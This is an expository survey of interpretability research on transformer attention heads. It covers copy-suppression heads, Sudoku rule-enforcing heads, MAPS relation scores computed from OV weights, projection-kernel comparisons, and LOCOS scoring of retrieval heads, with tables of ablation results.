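One hypothesis is that negative heads keep the model from being overconfident. Once a token's probability is close to 1, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is correct, but increases it substantially if the token is wrong. Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate the prediction on fewer tokens and make the model more overconfident. Head 10.7 spreads the prediction over more tokens and reduces overconfidence more than any other head. But this could be a side effect of suppressing copied tokens for another reason.

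Suppression may not always reduce confidence. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer, two-head attention-only model to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were 4.7 apart on average, both heads learned to copy, each handling part of the range. When the average gap was 2.2, one head gradually stopped copying its part and developed a negative diagonal in its OV table. This head made the model more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals propose that such heads lower confidence in a model that is often wrong, like GPT-2, and raise it in one that is usually right. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose, however, because the small model's heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head cannot respond to the copying head's prediction.

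The second theory is that negative heads correct naive copying. Once a text has used a word like "love", that word is more likely to appear again. Early heads may learn to repeat such words indiscriminately, and later heads may then learn when to suppress the repetition. If so, suppression should develop with copying or after it.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found this order in three Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Early in training, the models got worse at the name task while their general predictions improved. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 32% of the time. A group of heads was copying the repeated name, and when the researchers changed the name those heads read at its first mention, the heads' output changed to match.

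The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished 160-million-parameter model was almost inactive at that point:

| Training step | Attention to the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.85 | −1.34 |
| End of training | 0.93 | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's final weights into the step-2,000 checkpoint. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. The same change closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the one-billion-parameter model. Weak suppression therefore accounted for a large part of the early failure, but not all of it. The order of events fits the theory, but it doesn't show that copying caused suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data might produce the same order.

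*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) looks for copy suppression in six fully trained Pythia models, using the OV and QK tests developed for head 10.7. On the name task, the heads it found reduced the logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410-million-parameter model but only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. In the four smaller models, the logit lens shows that the preference for the correct name overshoots its final level in the middle layers and then falls. In the two largest, it peaks at the output. When the researchers followed four of the six models through training, suppression broadly grew and shrank with the overshoot. They suggest that suppression develops to correct the overshoot, but they observed only that the two occur together. Since the overshoot favours the correct name, the result fits the overconfidence theory at least as well as the naive-copying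 theory.

The third theory is that negative heads cancel the direct path's tendency to repeat the current token. GPT-2 has this tendency because it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The strongest negative heads the researchers found were in models that share the matrix this way. But Pythia models use separate matrices and still develop copy suppression, so sharing can't be the whole reason. Sharing may just make the heads stronger or easier to detect with these tables.

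The function words that head 10.7 doesn't suppress don't help us choose between the theories. Their unembedding vectors are short, which may make the model less confident about them and weakens the direct path's tendency to repeat them. Seeing "the" once is also little evidence about whether it will appear again, so there is no naive copying to correct.

### Ruling out digits in a Sudoku

Heads can also lower logits to enforce a rule. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* studies an eight-layer model trained on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. The model correctly completed 97.5% of test grids. In Sudoku, each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The model's vocabulary has 729 tokens for placing a digit, one for each digit in each cell, such as "5 in row 1, column 1".

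Many heads in the middle layers concentrate on one part of the grid. The researchers applied direct logit attribution (DLA) to these heads at the position just after the last clue, over 6,400 puzzles. One head attends to three neighbouring columns. If a column already contains a 5, the head lowers the logit of 5 in every cell of that column and slightly raises it in the other two columns. If the column has no 5, the head raises the logit of 5 throughout it. Heads that attend to rows and boxes behave the same way.

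The researchers then mean-ablated three of the heads and measured the logits of illegal placements, which repeat a digit in a row, column or box. The comparison regions are of the same type but outside the head's specialty:

| Head (counting from one) | Its region | Change in its own region | Change in a comparison region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
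| Layer 6, head 3 | central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Ablating the head made illegal placements more likely in its own region, as the attributions predicted, and less likely in the comparison regions. The effect therefore can't be a uniform shift in all the logits, which the softmax would ignore.

Unlike head 10.7, which lowers the token it attends to, these heads mostly lower other tokens. A clue that puts a 5 in one cell rules out a 5 in the other cells of its column, and each of those placements is a different token. In an OV table, most of this suppression would be off the diagonal, where the diagonal test for head 10.7 would miss it. The researchers measured what the heads wrote on actual puzzles, so their results do not show whether a table computed from raw embeddings would reveal the same rule. By the middle layers, each position holds information from other clues, and a head may be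 passing on some of it. The researchers don't explain what determines where the heads attend.

Suppressing illegal digits helps the model rank the options within a cell, but the choice of which cell to fill depends largely on the last MLP layer. This layer contains 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, and raise the logits of all nine digits in that cell by nearly the same amount. This works because the correct digit already ranks first within the cell in 98.8% of these cases. Ablating the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill lowered the logit of the correct placement by 11.4.

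## Six language models: naming heads' functions from their weights

Researchers found the name movers and head 10.7 by running GPT-2 small on prompts, then used the OV table to check what those heads do. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva start from the table instead. In their method, MAPS ("Mapping Attention head ParameterS"), they compute the table for every head in a model and look in it for known relations between words, such as a country and its capital. They apply it to six models, GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, which makes 5,120 tables.

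### The relation score

MAPS represents a relation as a list of token pairs, each with a source s and a target t, such as France and Paris. For each pair, the researcher takes the column for s and checks whether t is among the k output tokens with the highest entries. The relation score is the share of pairs that pass:

relation score = (pairs with t in the top k of column s) / (all pairs)

A head that puts the right capital in the top k for 24 of 32 countries scores 0.75. When t is the same as s, this measure is similar to the copy score for name movers. To measure suppression, Elhelo and Geva reverse the sign of the table, as Wang and colleagues did for the negative name movers.

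They collected pairs for 20 relations of four kinds: algorithmic (a word and its first letter), knowledge (a country and its capital), linguistic (a verb and its past tense) and translation (an English word and its Spanish equivalent). Both words in a pair had to be single tokens. They first passed the embeddings through the first MLP layer for every model except the largest, Llama-3.1 70B, which gave better results without this step.

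| | k for copying and name copying | k for other relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and Pythia | 1 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1 | 3 | 25 |

Llama-3.1 needs a larger k because variants of the same word can fill the top places in a column. Its vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in the other models, and many of its tokens are such variants. It has 13 tokens for "water", including French, German and Spanish ones, while GPT-2 has five.

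A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. To see whether a head could reach this by chance, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices with the same average and spread as the real OV matrices in each layer. No random matrix reached 15% in five of the six models. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

But the comparison with random matrices doesn't rule out heads that raise the same tokens whatever they attend to. The Pythia models have only 32 country–capital pairs, so a head that always put the same ten capitals on top would score 0.31. The problem is worse for nouns and pronouns. Hundreds of nouns share a handful of pronouns, so a head that raised every pronoun for every source would score close to 1. This concern is realistic because Elhelo and Geva also found that heads in deeper layers tend to map many inputs to a small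 set of outputs. However, the best heads for capitals score too high to be explained this way, with 0.98 in GPT-2 xl, 0.97 in Pythia 12B and 0.87 in Llama-3.1 70B.

Most of the heads that passed were in the middle and upper layers, and 20 to 36% of them suppressed at least one relation. MAPS also recovered the heads that Merullo and colleagues had linked to capital cities in GPT-2 medium, along with 15 others. Scores for a relation varied gradually between heads, rather than being high for a few and near zero for the rest. For capitals, 31 heads passed in Pythia 12B and 60 in GPT-2 xl.

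In the Llama-3.1 models, which use grouped-query attention, heads that share key and value weights often had the same relation or its suppressing version. These heads get the same value vector from each source and differ only in where they attend and how they write the result.

### Do the scores match what heads write?

The table assumes that a source position holds only its token. To check the scores on real inputs, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts that end with the source word, such as "This is a document about England". They multiplied each head's output at that word by the unembedding and counted how often the target was in the top k. Across all heads in the model, they then correlated this second score with the one computed from the weights.

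They did this once with normal attention and once with the head forced to attend only to the source word. Even in the forced version, the head reads a vector that earlier layers have changed. The results for Llama-3.1 8B include:

| Relation | Correlation, forced attention | Correlation, normal attention | Best head's score from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
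| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

With forced attention, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations tested in this model. No head reached the 15% threshold for the work-to-location relation (such as "chef" and "kitchen"), so there was little basis for a correlation between the two scores.

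Normal attention lowered the correlations more in some other models. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.88 to 0.45. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small shows how this can happen. Its score for copying names is 0.88 from the weights, but only 0.23 from its outputs on "This is a document about" followed by a name. The score from outputs rises to 0.92 on prompts that first give examples of names being repeated. The table correctly describes what this head can do, but the rest of the prompt affects how much it attends to the name.

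The scores also worked for words that the tokeniser splits, even though the table has no single column for such a word. Elhelo and Geva tested 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting. In 53 of them, the correlation for split words was at most 0.05 lower than for whole words, and in the other 11 it was up to 0.13 lower.

### Removing the heads

A head may write the right capital without the model needing it. To test this, Elhelo and Geva ranked the heads by their score for a relation and set the outputs of the top ones to zero at the last position of the prompt. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen other heads. They also measured the damage to control tasks, which use other relations. The accuracies for Pythia 12B include:

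| Relation | Heads removed | Intact model | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Word to first letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

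The control tasks are a better comparison here than the random heads. Elhelo and Geva drew the random heads from the whole model, while relation heads cluster in the middle and upper layers, so removing random heads might do less damage because of where they are. The control tasks avoid this problem because the model is tested on them with the same relation heads removed. Without the heads for capitals, the model could no longer name any capitals, but it did as well as before on the control tasks. This is strong evidence that the scores pick out heads with a specific role.

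The result is weaker for comparatives, where accuracy on the control tasks fell by about a third. In GPT-2 xl, removing 99 heads for object to superclass (such as "tiger" and "animal") lowered accuracy on that task from 0.71 to 0.32, but it also lowered accuracy on the control task from 0.71 to 0.41. Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks for which fewer than 15% of the removed heads also implemented the control relation. The drop in control accuracy therefore came mostly from heads that the control task needed even though their tables did not show it, or from the crude method of setting so many outputs to zero.

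These experiments also removed many heads with low scores. In Pythia 12B, only 31 heads passed the threshold for capitals, but 75 had been removed by the time accuracy reached zero. This shows that the model relies on at least some of the removed heads, but not that each labelled head contributes.

In Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model, removing the heads for some relations had little effect on accuracy. Removing 154 heads for nouns and pronouns left accuracy at 0.98, whereas removing 205 heads for name copying cut it from 0.99 to 0.05. MLP layers or low-scoring heads may supply the pronoun, or later components may compensate for the missing heads.

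### Naming a function without a list of relations

A list of relations can only find what someone thought to put on it. Elhelo and Geva therefore also work in the other direction, starting with a head and asking what it does. The simplest way is to read the largest entries in its table, but tokens with long embedding vectors tend to dominate these, and they may all come from a single column. Elhelo and Geva instead rank the source tokens by how much the head amplifies them:

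amplification of token s = length of W_OV e_s / length of e_s

where e_s is the token's embedding. Dividing by the embedding's length removes its advantage. They take the 30 most amplified tokens, list the five highest outputs for each, and give the list to the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o then describes the pattern or answers that it is unclear.

| Head (layer, then head) | Source token | Highest outputs |
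|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, 16.11 | week | month, months, season |
| Pythia 6.9B, 15.3 | Roosevelt | 1943, 1941, 1936 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 22.13 | retinal | eye, ophthal, ocular |
| GPT-2 xl, 26.2 | Jedi | lightsaber, Kenobi, droid |

Head 16.11 extends periods of time, so it also maps "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". None of the 20 relations covers this.

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60 to 96% in the middle and upper layers, and 20 to 60% in the early and last ones.

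Five graduate students checked the descriptions for 272 of these heads. They counted a pattern as visible if it held for at least 20 of the 30 source tokens. GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. In 87% of its errors, it described a pattern that the students could not see. The students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions of real patterns as poor. If the sample is representative, GPT-4o invented patterns for about 17% of the heads and missed them for about 3%, so the share of heads with a visible pattern would be closer to 47% than 62%.

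Newer language models can also examine the weights themselves, though their answers may still reflect expectations more than evidence. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small models that predict text one character at a time. Without the embedding and unembedding, Claude could not build a table labelled with characters, but in all 15 attempts its list of copying heads included the one Kundu had measured. Claude also named English as the training language each time, although only one model had been trained on English. The others were trained on Python code and Japanese in Latin letters. In the study Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra correctly named the language of each model it was given in all six attempts.

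### Why the value vector is not enough

MAPS multiplies the value and output weights together before interpreting anything as tokens. The value vector holds the information that the head carries from the source, but its numbers have no fixed meaning without the output matrix.

For any invertible matrix R of the right size (64 by 64 for a head dimension of 64), we can replace W_V with R W_V and W_O with W_O R⁻¹. The product is

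W_O R⁻¹ R W_V = W_O W_V

so the head writes exactly what it wrote before, while its value vectors can change completely. In the three-token example from the first section, the value matrix was the row (1, 0) and the output matrix was the column (0, 2). Changing these to (−1, 0) and (0, −2) reverses the sign of every value and leaves the table as it was. Training has no reason to prefer one version over the other.

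Katz and Belinkov's *VISIT* (2023) confirmed this on 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium answered correctly. They read each head's averaged value vector as tokens, with and without the output matrix, and compared its top 50 tokens with those of the whole attention layer's output. They found no relationship without the output matrix, but with it the overlap grew in deeper layers, apart from a drop near the end. They conclude that the entries of a value vector are coefficients that set how much of each column of W_O the head writes.

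### What the tables leave out

A relation score can only detect functions that someone can express as pairs of tokens. Elhelo and Geva name idioms and positional features as examples of what it misses.

Early layers are harder to read for a different reason, because their heads mostly write for later layers rather than for the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 is a previous-token head that takes part in the name task. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the head's weights into smaller components and looks at what the head carries from "John" to the next word, "went". The components write features that mean "this word follows a name" and "this word follows a name like John or James". Later heads can use these features, but an OV table would show only the features' incidental effect on the next token's logits.

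MAPS also leaves out bias terms, the constants that some models add to the value vector and to the attention layer's output. Because attention weights sum to one, the value bias b_V adds the same vector, W_O b_V, wherever the head attends, so it can't carry any information about the source. It can still change a column's top k tokens, since it raises some outputs for every source. Elhelo and Geva included the value bias when they measured the heads' outputs, so their correlations already allow for this mismatch.

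The largest omission is the QK circuit. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, describe a head whose OV circuit works but which attends to the wrong word. The prompt says that Michelle has a burger, Helen has a papaya and Carol has a cannon, and ends with "Michelle owns a kind of", so the right answer is "food". The researchers confirmed from the weights that head 11 in layer 16 maps objects to their categories, but the head attended most to "cannon" instead of "burger".

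Xiao and colleagues used a modified version of Pythia 6.9B that lets heads share attention weights. Two other heads in the layer attended to "burger", and head 11 attended to it too after borrowing their attention weights. Xiao and colleagues found that neither of those two heads could turn an object into its category. An ordinary transformer cannot combine one head's attention with another head's OV matrix, so head 11 would have kept attending to "cannon" in such a model. A relation score would be the same with or without sharing.

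### Does one head have one function?

MAPS assigns many heads more than one function. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the labelled heads had relations from at least two of the four categories. The figure was 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama-3.1 models. All five name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small also scored on several other relations.

Some of these extra functions may be a single function counted more than once. Related words have similar unembedding vectors, so a head that copies "high" may also raise "higher" and be labeled with both copying and comparatives, which belong to different categories. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small may be a similar case. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, by Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, notes that this negative name mover also suppresses copying and scores highly as an induction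 head. But copy suppression explains the head's effect on names, and it could also explain the induction score, because the head attends to tokens that the model is about to predict.

Yamagiwa and colleagues themselves compare heads without using labels, by treating each set of weights as a subspace. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but a head's output matrix can write to only 64 of them, and its value matrix can read from only 64. If U and U′ hold perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, their overlap, the projection kernel, is

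PK = sum of the squared entries of U^T U′

The projection kernel is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 64 for identical ones. If two subspaces share ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. Its expected value for two random subspaces is 64²/768, or about 5.3. Unlike the composition measure that Elhage and colleagues used, the projection kernel does not depend on how strongly a head reads or writes in each direction.

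To find which tokens a head is associated with, the researchers projected each token's centred and normalised unembedding vector onto the head's output subspace and listed the tokens with the longest projections. Personal pronouns are at the top of the list for head 9.4, and the list for head 10.6 has many words about politics. But when the researchers averaged the heads' effects on token probabilities over ordinary text, they could not find a meaningful interpretation. The length of a projection doesn't depend on sign, so a head that lowers the logits of political words would have the same list as one that raises them. The list also doesn't show which source tokens produce the effect, as the columns of an OV table do.

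The subspaces were more useful for finding connections between heads. Head 4.7 stood out because its value weights read from directions that many earlier heads write to, and its output weights write to directions that many later heads read. The researchers then checked its attention pattern and found that it attends mostly to its own position. They call it an identity head, and they identified its function from where it attends and which heads it connects rather than from its tokens.

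Other work suggests that a group of heads can share a function. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how closely every component's output weights align with every later component's input weights, then grouped the heads by these links. One group contained all five known induction heads and two of the three name movers, and ablating it removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from the context. A function that involves many heads may still depend on very few directions. Wang found a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that is critical for induction, and deleting it removed 82 to 96% of the copying ability in six models, the largest of them Pythia 6.9B.

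Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use parts of weight matrices as the unit instead of heads. They write each weight matrix in a small four-layer model as a sum of parts, each the product of one column and one row. Training selects parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any input and still works when any combination of the others is removed. A part can extend over all the heads in a layer, as most of the query and key parts do in the layer they studied.

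Head 1 in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally label it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query part and one key part, which are active on nearly every token. Both parts have their largest weights in head 1 but also have substantial weights in other heads. When the researchers removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. The behaviour is therefore spread across several heads, and head 1 also helps with a second behaviour, attending to earlier punctuation and line breaks.

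To test whether these heads all carry the same information from the previous token, they then compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the write subspaces about as much or slightly more. This suggests that the heads carry mostly different information, which would let the layer move more information than fits through one head's value vector. However, the researchers call the effects very weak, and unrelated heads would also be expected to show a lack of overlap. The evidence that several heads share the attention behaviour is much stronger, because it includes an intervention.

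Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" after "it" or "there". Its weights are mostly in head 3, with some in head 5 and almost none in the layer's other heads.

A researcher who scores each head's table separately can miss a behaviour to which several heads contribute. Katz and Belinkov give an example from GPT-2 with the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". In one attention layer, the head with the largest output writes Japanese concepts such as "Yamato", and another writes words related to "cities". Neither head's top token is "Tokyo", but the sum of their outputs favours it. When the logit lens is applied to the residual stream, the probability of "Tokyo" rises from below 1% before the layer to 25% after it.

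Suppose, for example, that one head adds 5 to the logit of "Yamato" and 3 to "Tokyo", while the other adds 5 to "cities" and 3 to "Tokyo". Together they add 6 to "Tokyo" and only 5 to each of the others. A relation score with k set to 1 would not count the capital for either head, and a larger k would help only if "Tokyo" were among the top k tokens in the column for "Japan". To find the answer from the tables, the researcher has to multiply each head's columns by its attention weights on this prompt and add the results before looking for the highest token.

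## Retrieval heads in long contexts: scoring what heads write

Relation scores are computed from a model's weights alone, so they can't capture a fact that appears only in the prompt. Suppose we read in the middle of a long text that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question at the end is which character has been to France. We wouldn't expect the column for "Tower" in a head's OV table to favour "Yuki". But if earlier layers have added information about Yuki to the residual stream at "Tower", a head that attends there can still raise the logit of "Yuki". Gema and colleagues look for such heads with Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which replaces the token embedding in the OV table with the actual vector at each position.

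### Finding heads by where they attend

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "retrieval heads" for heads that copy requested information from anywhere in a long text. They found these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must answer a question about a short sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). One needle is a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco.

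A head counts as retrieving an output token if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds that same token. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it retrieves, averaged over about 600 tests. Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. When the researchers masked the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, every model's test score fell below 50%, while masking random heads did much less damage. Without the top heads, the models still wrote fluent answers, but the answers were false.

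This score can't detect a head that attends to "Tower" and writes "Yuki", because the two tokens differ. Most methods for finding specialised heads still rely on attention patterns, according to *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026). For example, *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) measures how strongly a head attends from the question to the relevant evidence, then subtracts how strongly it attends to the same evidence when the question is uninformative.

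Gema and colleagues test their heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark that *NOLIMA* (2025) introduced to minimise the words a question shares with its needle. The needle still contains the character's name, so a head can copy the answer, but the model can't find the needle by matching words from the question. The highest retrieval score of any head fell from 0.97 to 0.03 on this benchmark. Gema and colleagues attribute the fall to heads attending to tokens other than the answer. The needle's length may also contribute, because Wu and colleagues' definition divides by the number of tokens in the needle. A head that perfectly copied a one-token name from a 12-token needle would score only 0.08.

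### The LOCOS score

Let y be the correct answer token, u_y its row in the unembedding, and a_j the head's attention weight on source position j, which holds the vector x_j. The contribution of position j to the answer's logit is

φ_j = a_j × (u_y · W_OV x_j)

This is direct logit attribution (DLA) split by source position. The paper illustrates it with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower":

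| | Attention weight | Contribution to the logit of "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | about 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | 1.3 |

Head A's output is orthogonal to the unembedding vector of "Yuki", so it doesn't change that logit however strongly the head attends. Head B adds 1.3 to the logit with an attention weight of only 0.08, or about 16 per unit of attention. A ranking by attention would still put head A first.

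Some heads may raise "Yuki" wherever they attend, perhaps because the name is common. To discount these, LOCOS subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length would contribute. If the needle has m of the text's N tokens, then

score = (sum of φ_j inside the needle) − m/(N − m) × (sum of φ_j outside it)

In the paper's worked example, which also uses made-up numbers, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. A head's final score is the average over all the answer tokens that the model generates correctly.

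If a head wrote the same amount towards the answer from every position, the LOCOS score would measure only how much more attention the needle receives than other text. Scoring by attention is therefore a special case of LOCOS.

The formula uses the answer's logit rather than a logit difference, so a head that raised the logits of all the characters' names equally when attending to the needle would score highly, although it would not help the model choose Yuki.

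### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Gema and colleagues scored the heads of six models on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The models were Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They then ablated the top-scoring heads and tested the models on 800 other NoLiMa questions.

The intervention they call mean ablation replaces a head's query with an average query, rather than replacing its output. The head's attention then no longer depends on the question and spreads roughly evenly over the text, so the head still writes a blend of what it reads there.

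They graded the answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the correct one, and divides its length by that of the correct answer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 when intact. Its scores after ablation were:

| Ranking used to choose the heads | Top 5 ablated | Top 50 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score on the standard needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
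| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so 50 is about 4% of them. Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. In five of the six models, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero, and in Qwen3-32B it fell to 0.077.

LOCOS differs from the retrieval score in two ways, since it measures what a head writes and also compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate the two, the researchers built a control that makes the same comparison using attention weights alone:

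| Model | Heads ablated | Score with LOCOS heads ablated | Score with attention-only heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

On Qwen3-8B, about half of the improvement over the retrieval score therefore comes from the comparison with other text, which needs no OV circuit. In Gemma-3-12B, ablating the heads LOCOS found also did more damage than ablating those found by the attention-only control. The two methods did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1, but in Gemma-3-27B the control did much better once the researchers ablated 20 or more heads. They conclude that including the OV circuit mainly makes the method more reliable across models.

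In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between attention and output in four vision-language models. They gave the models several images and a question about an object, such as a zebra, that appeared in only one of them. They then ranked heads by how reliably each head put the most attention on the right image. On a separate benchmark, the best of these "pointer" heads picked the right image out of ten 79 to 84% of the time, compared with 57% for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

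For a second ranking, Park and colleagues trained a small network on each head's output to identify the right image among 1,200 candidates. The two rankings shared only 35 to 47 of their top 100 heads. Ablating these shared heads reduced accuracy most consistently. Ablating heads found only in the attention ranking had a modest effect, and ablating those found only in the output ranking had little more effect than ablating random heads. This supports a score like LOCOS, which multiplies attention by output and so requires both. But the shared heads may also be the strongest in each ranking, which would make their removal more damaging anyway.

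### Effects on other tasks

Gema and colleagues checked whether removing the LOCOS heads impairs retrieval specifically or the model in general. They tested the ablated models on questions that need no retrieval from the prompt, such as which country Paris belongs to, who the mother of Jesus is, and what 47 + 23 equals. Accuracy on these questions stayed near its normal level even when the models could no longer answer the NoLiMa questions.

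Ablating the top heads also lowered scores on the standard needle test in five of the six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa. Some of these heads therefore seem to help with quotation as well.

The researchers also ablated the top 50 heads on two long-context benchmarks that they had not used to choose the heads. Answering MuSiQue questions requires combining facts from several paragraphs. BABILong questions are about where an object is after people have moved it around. The text mentions each room many times, so the model has to follow the object's movements to answer correctly. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong.

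Results for the other models were more mixed. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight and lowered it more than the alternatives did in six. On MuSiQue, ablating the heads with the highest retrieval scores lowered accuracy more for both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1. On BABILong, ablating those heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while ablating LOCOS heads lowered it in all six.

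### The circularity objection

LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit. Removing them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything, so the ablation results may follow almost entirely from how the heads were selected.

Gema and colleagues respond by ablating the 50 heads with the lowest scores, all negative. They interpret a negative score as a sign that a head raises the answer's logit mainly from text outside the needle. The models do about as well without these heads as they do with random heads ablated, which suggests that removing a large contribution to the answer does not always cause failure.

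This reply is weaker than it looks because, as the paper acknowledges in an appendix, a head can also get a negative score by attending to the needle and lowering the answer's logit. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small behave like this. Removing such a head would raise the answer's logit, so the model would also keep answering correctly if the objection were right.

The length adjustment makes this second explanation more likely for strongly negative scores. With a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text, LOCOS divides the contribution from outside the needle by 249. To score −1, a head that contributed nothing from the needle would have to add 249 to the answer's logit from the rest of the text, while a head that lowers the logit from the needle would only have to lower it by 1. Grouping the lowest-scoring heads by the sign of their contribution from the needle would show how many are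 of each kind.

The results on other benchmarks answer the objection better. The answers in MuSiQue and BABILong played no part in choosing the heads, yet Qwen3-8B lost most of its ability to find those answers when these heads were ablated. The effects were less consistent for Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1, so this reply is less convincing for those models. The attention-only control also avoids the circularity because it never uses the answer's unembedding vector, and ablating the heads it selected was still very damaging. That is evidence that attending to the needle matters, but not that the OV part of the score finds the right heads.

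### Correcting for later layers

LOCOS replaces the token embedding but keeps the OV table's other assumption, that a head's output reaches the unembedding unchanged. It also omits the final normalisation, which Gema and colleagues treat as rescaling all heads' outputs about equally at a given answer token.

The assumption is most accurate for late heads, so it could bias the score towards them. The highest scores were concentrated in late layers in Gemma-3-27B and all three Qwen3 models. To test whether the assumption caused this, the researchers used the tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) developed as an improvement on the logit lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

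What the layers skipped by the logit lens add is not zero on average, and different layers may represent the same information along different directions. The tuned lens therefore replaces an intermediate vector h with

A h + b

before applying the final normalisation and the unembedding. The vector b stands in for the average output of the later layers, and the matrix A translates between the directions that the two layers use. Each layer has its own A and b. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only these, to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones.

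Belrose and colleagues found that the correction can be large. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's predictions, averaged over many texts, diverged from the model's average predictions by about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less of this bias.

To correct the LOCOS score, Gema and colleagues put A between the head's output and the unembedding:

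φ_j = a_j × (u_y · A W_OV x_j)

The vector b drops out because it is the same for every source position. The correction can approximate the typical effect of later layers, but it can't reproduce an MLP layer's non-linear response to a particular prompt. It also applies A to the output of a single head, although A was fitted to whole residual streams.

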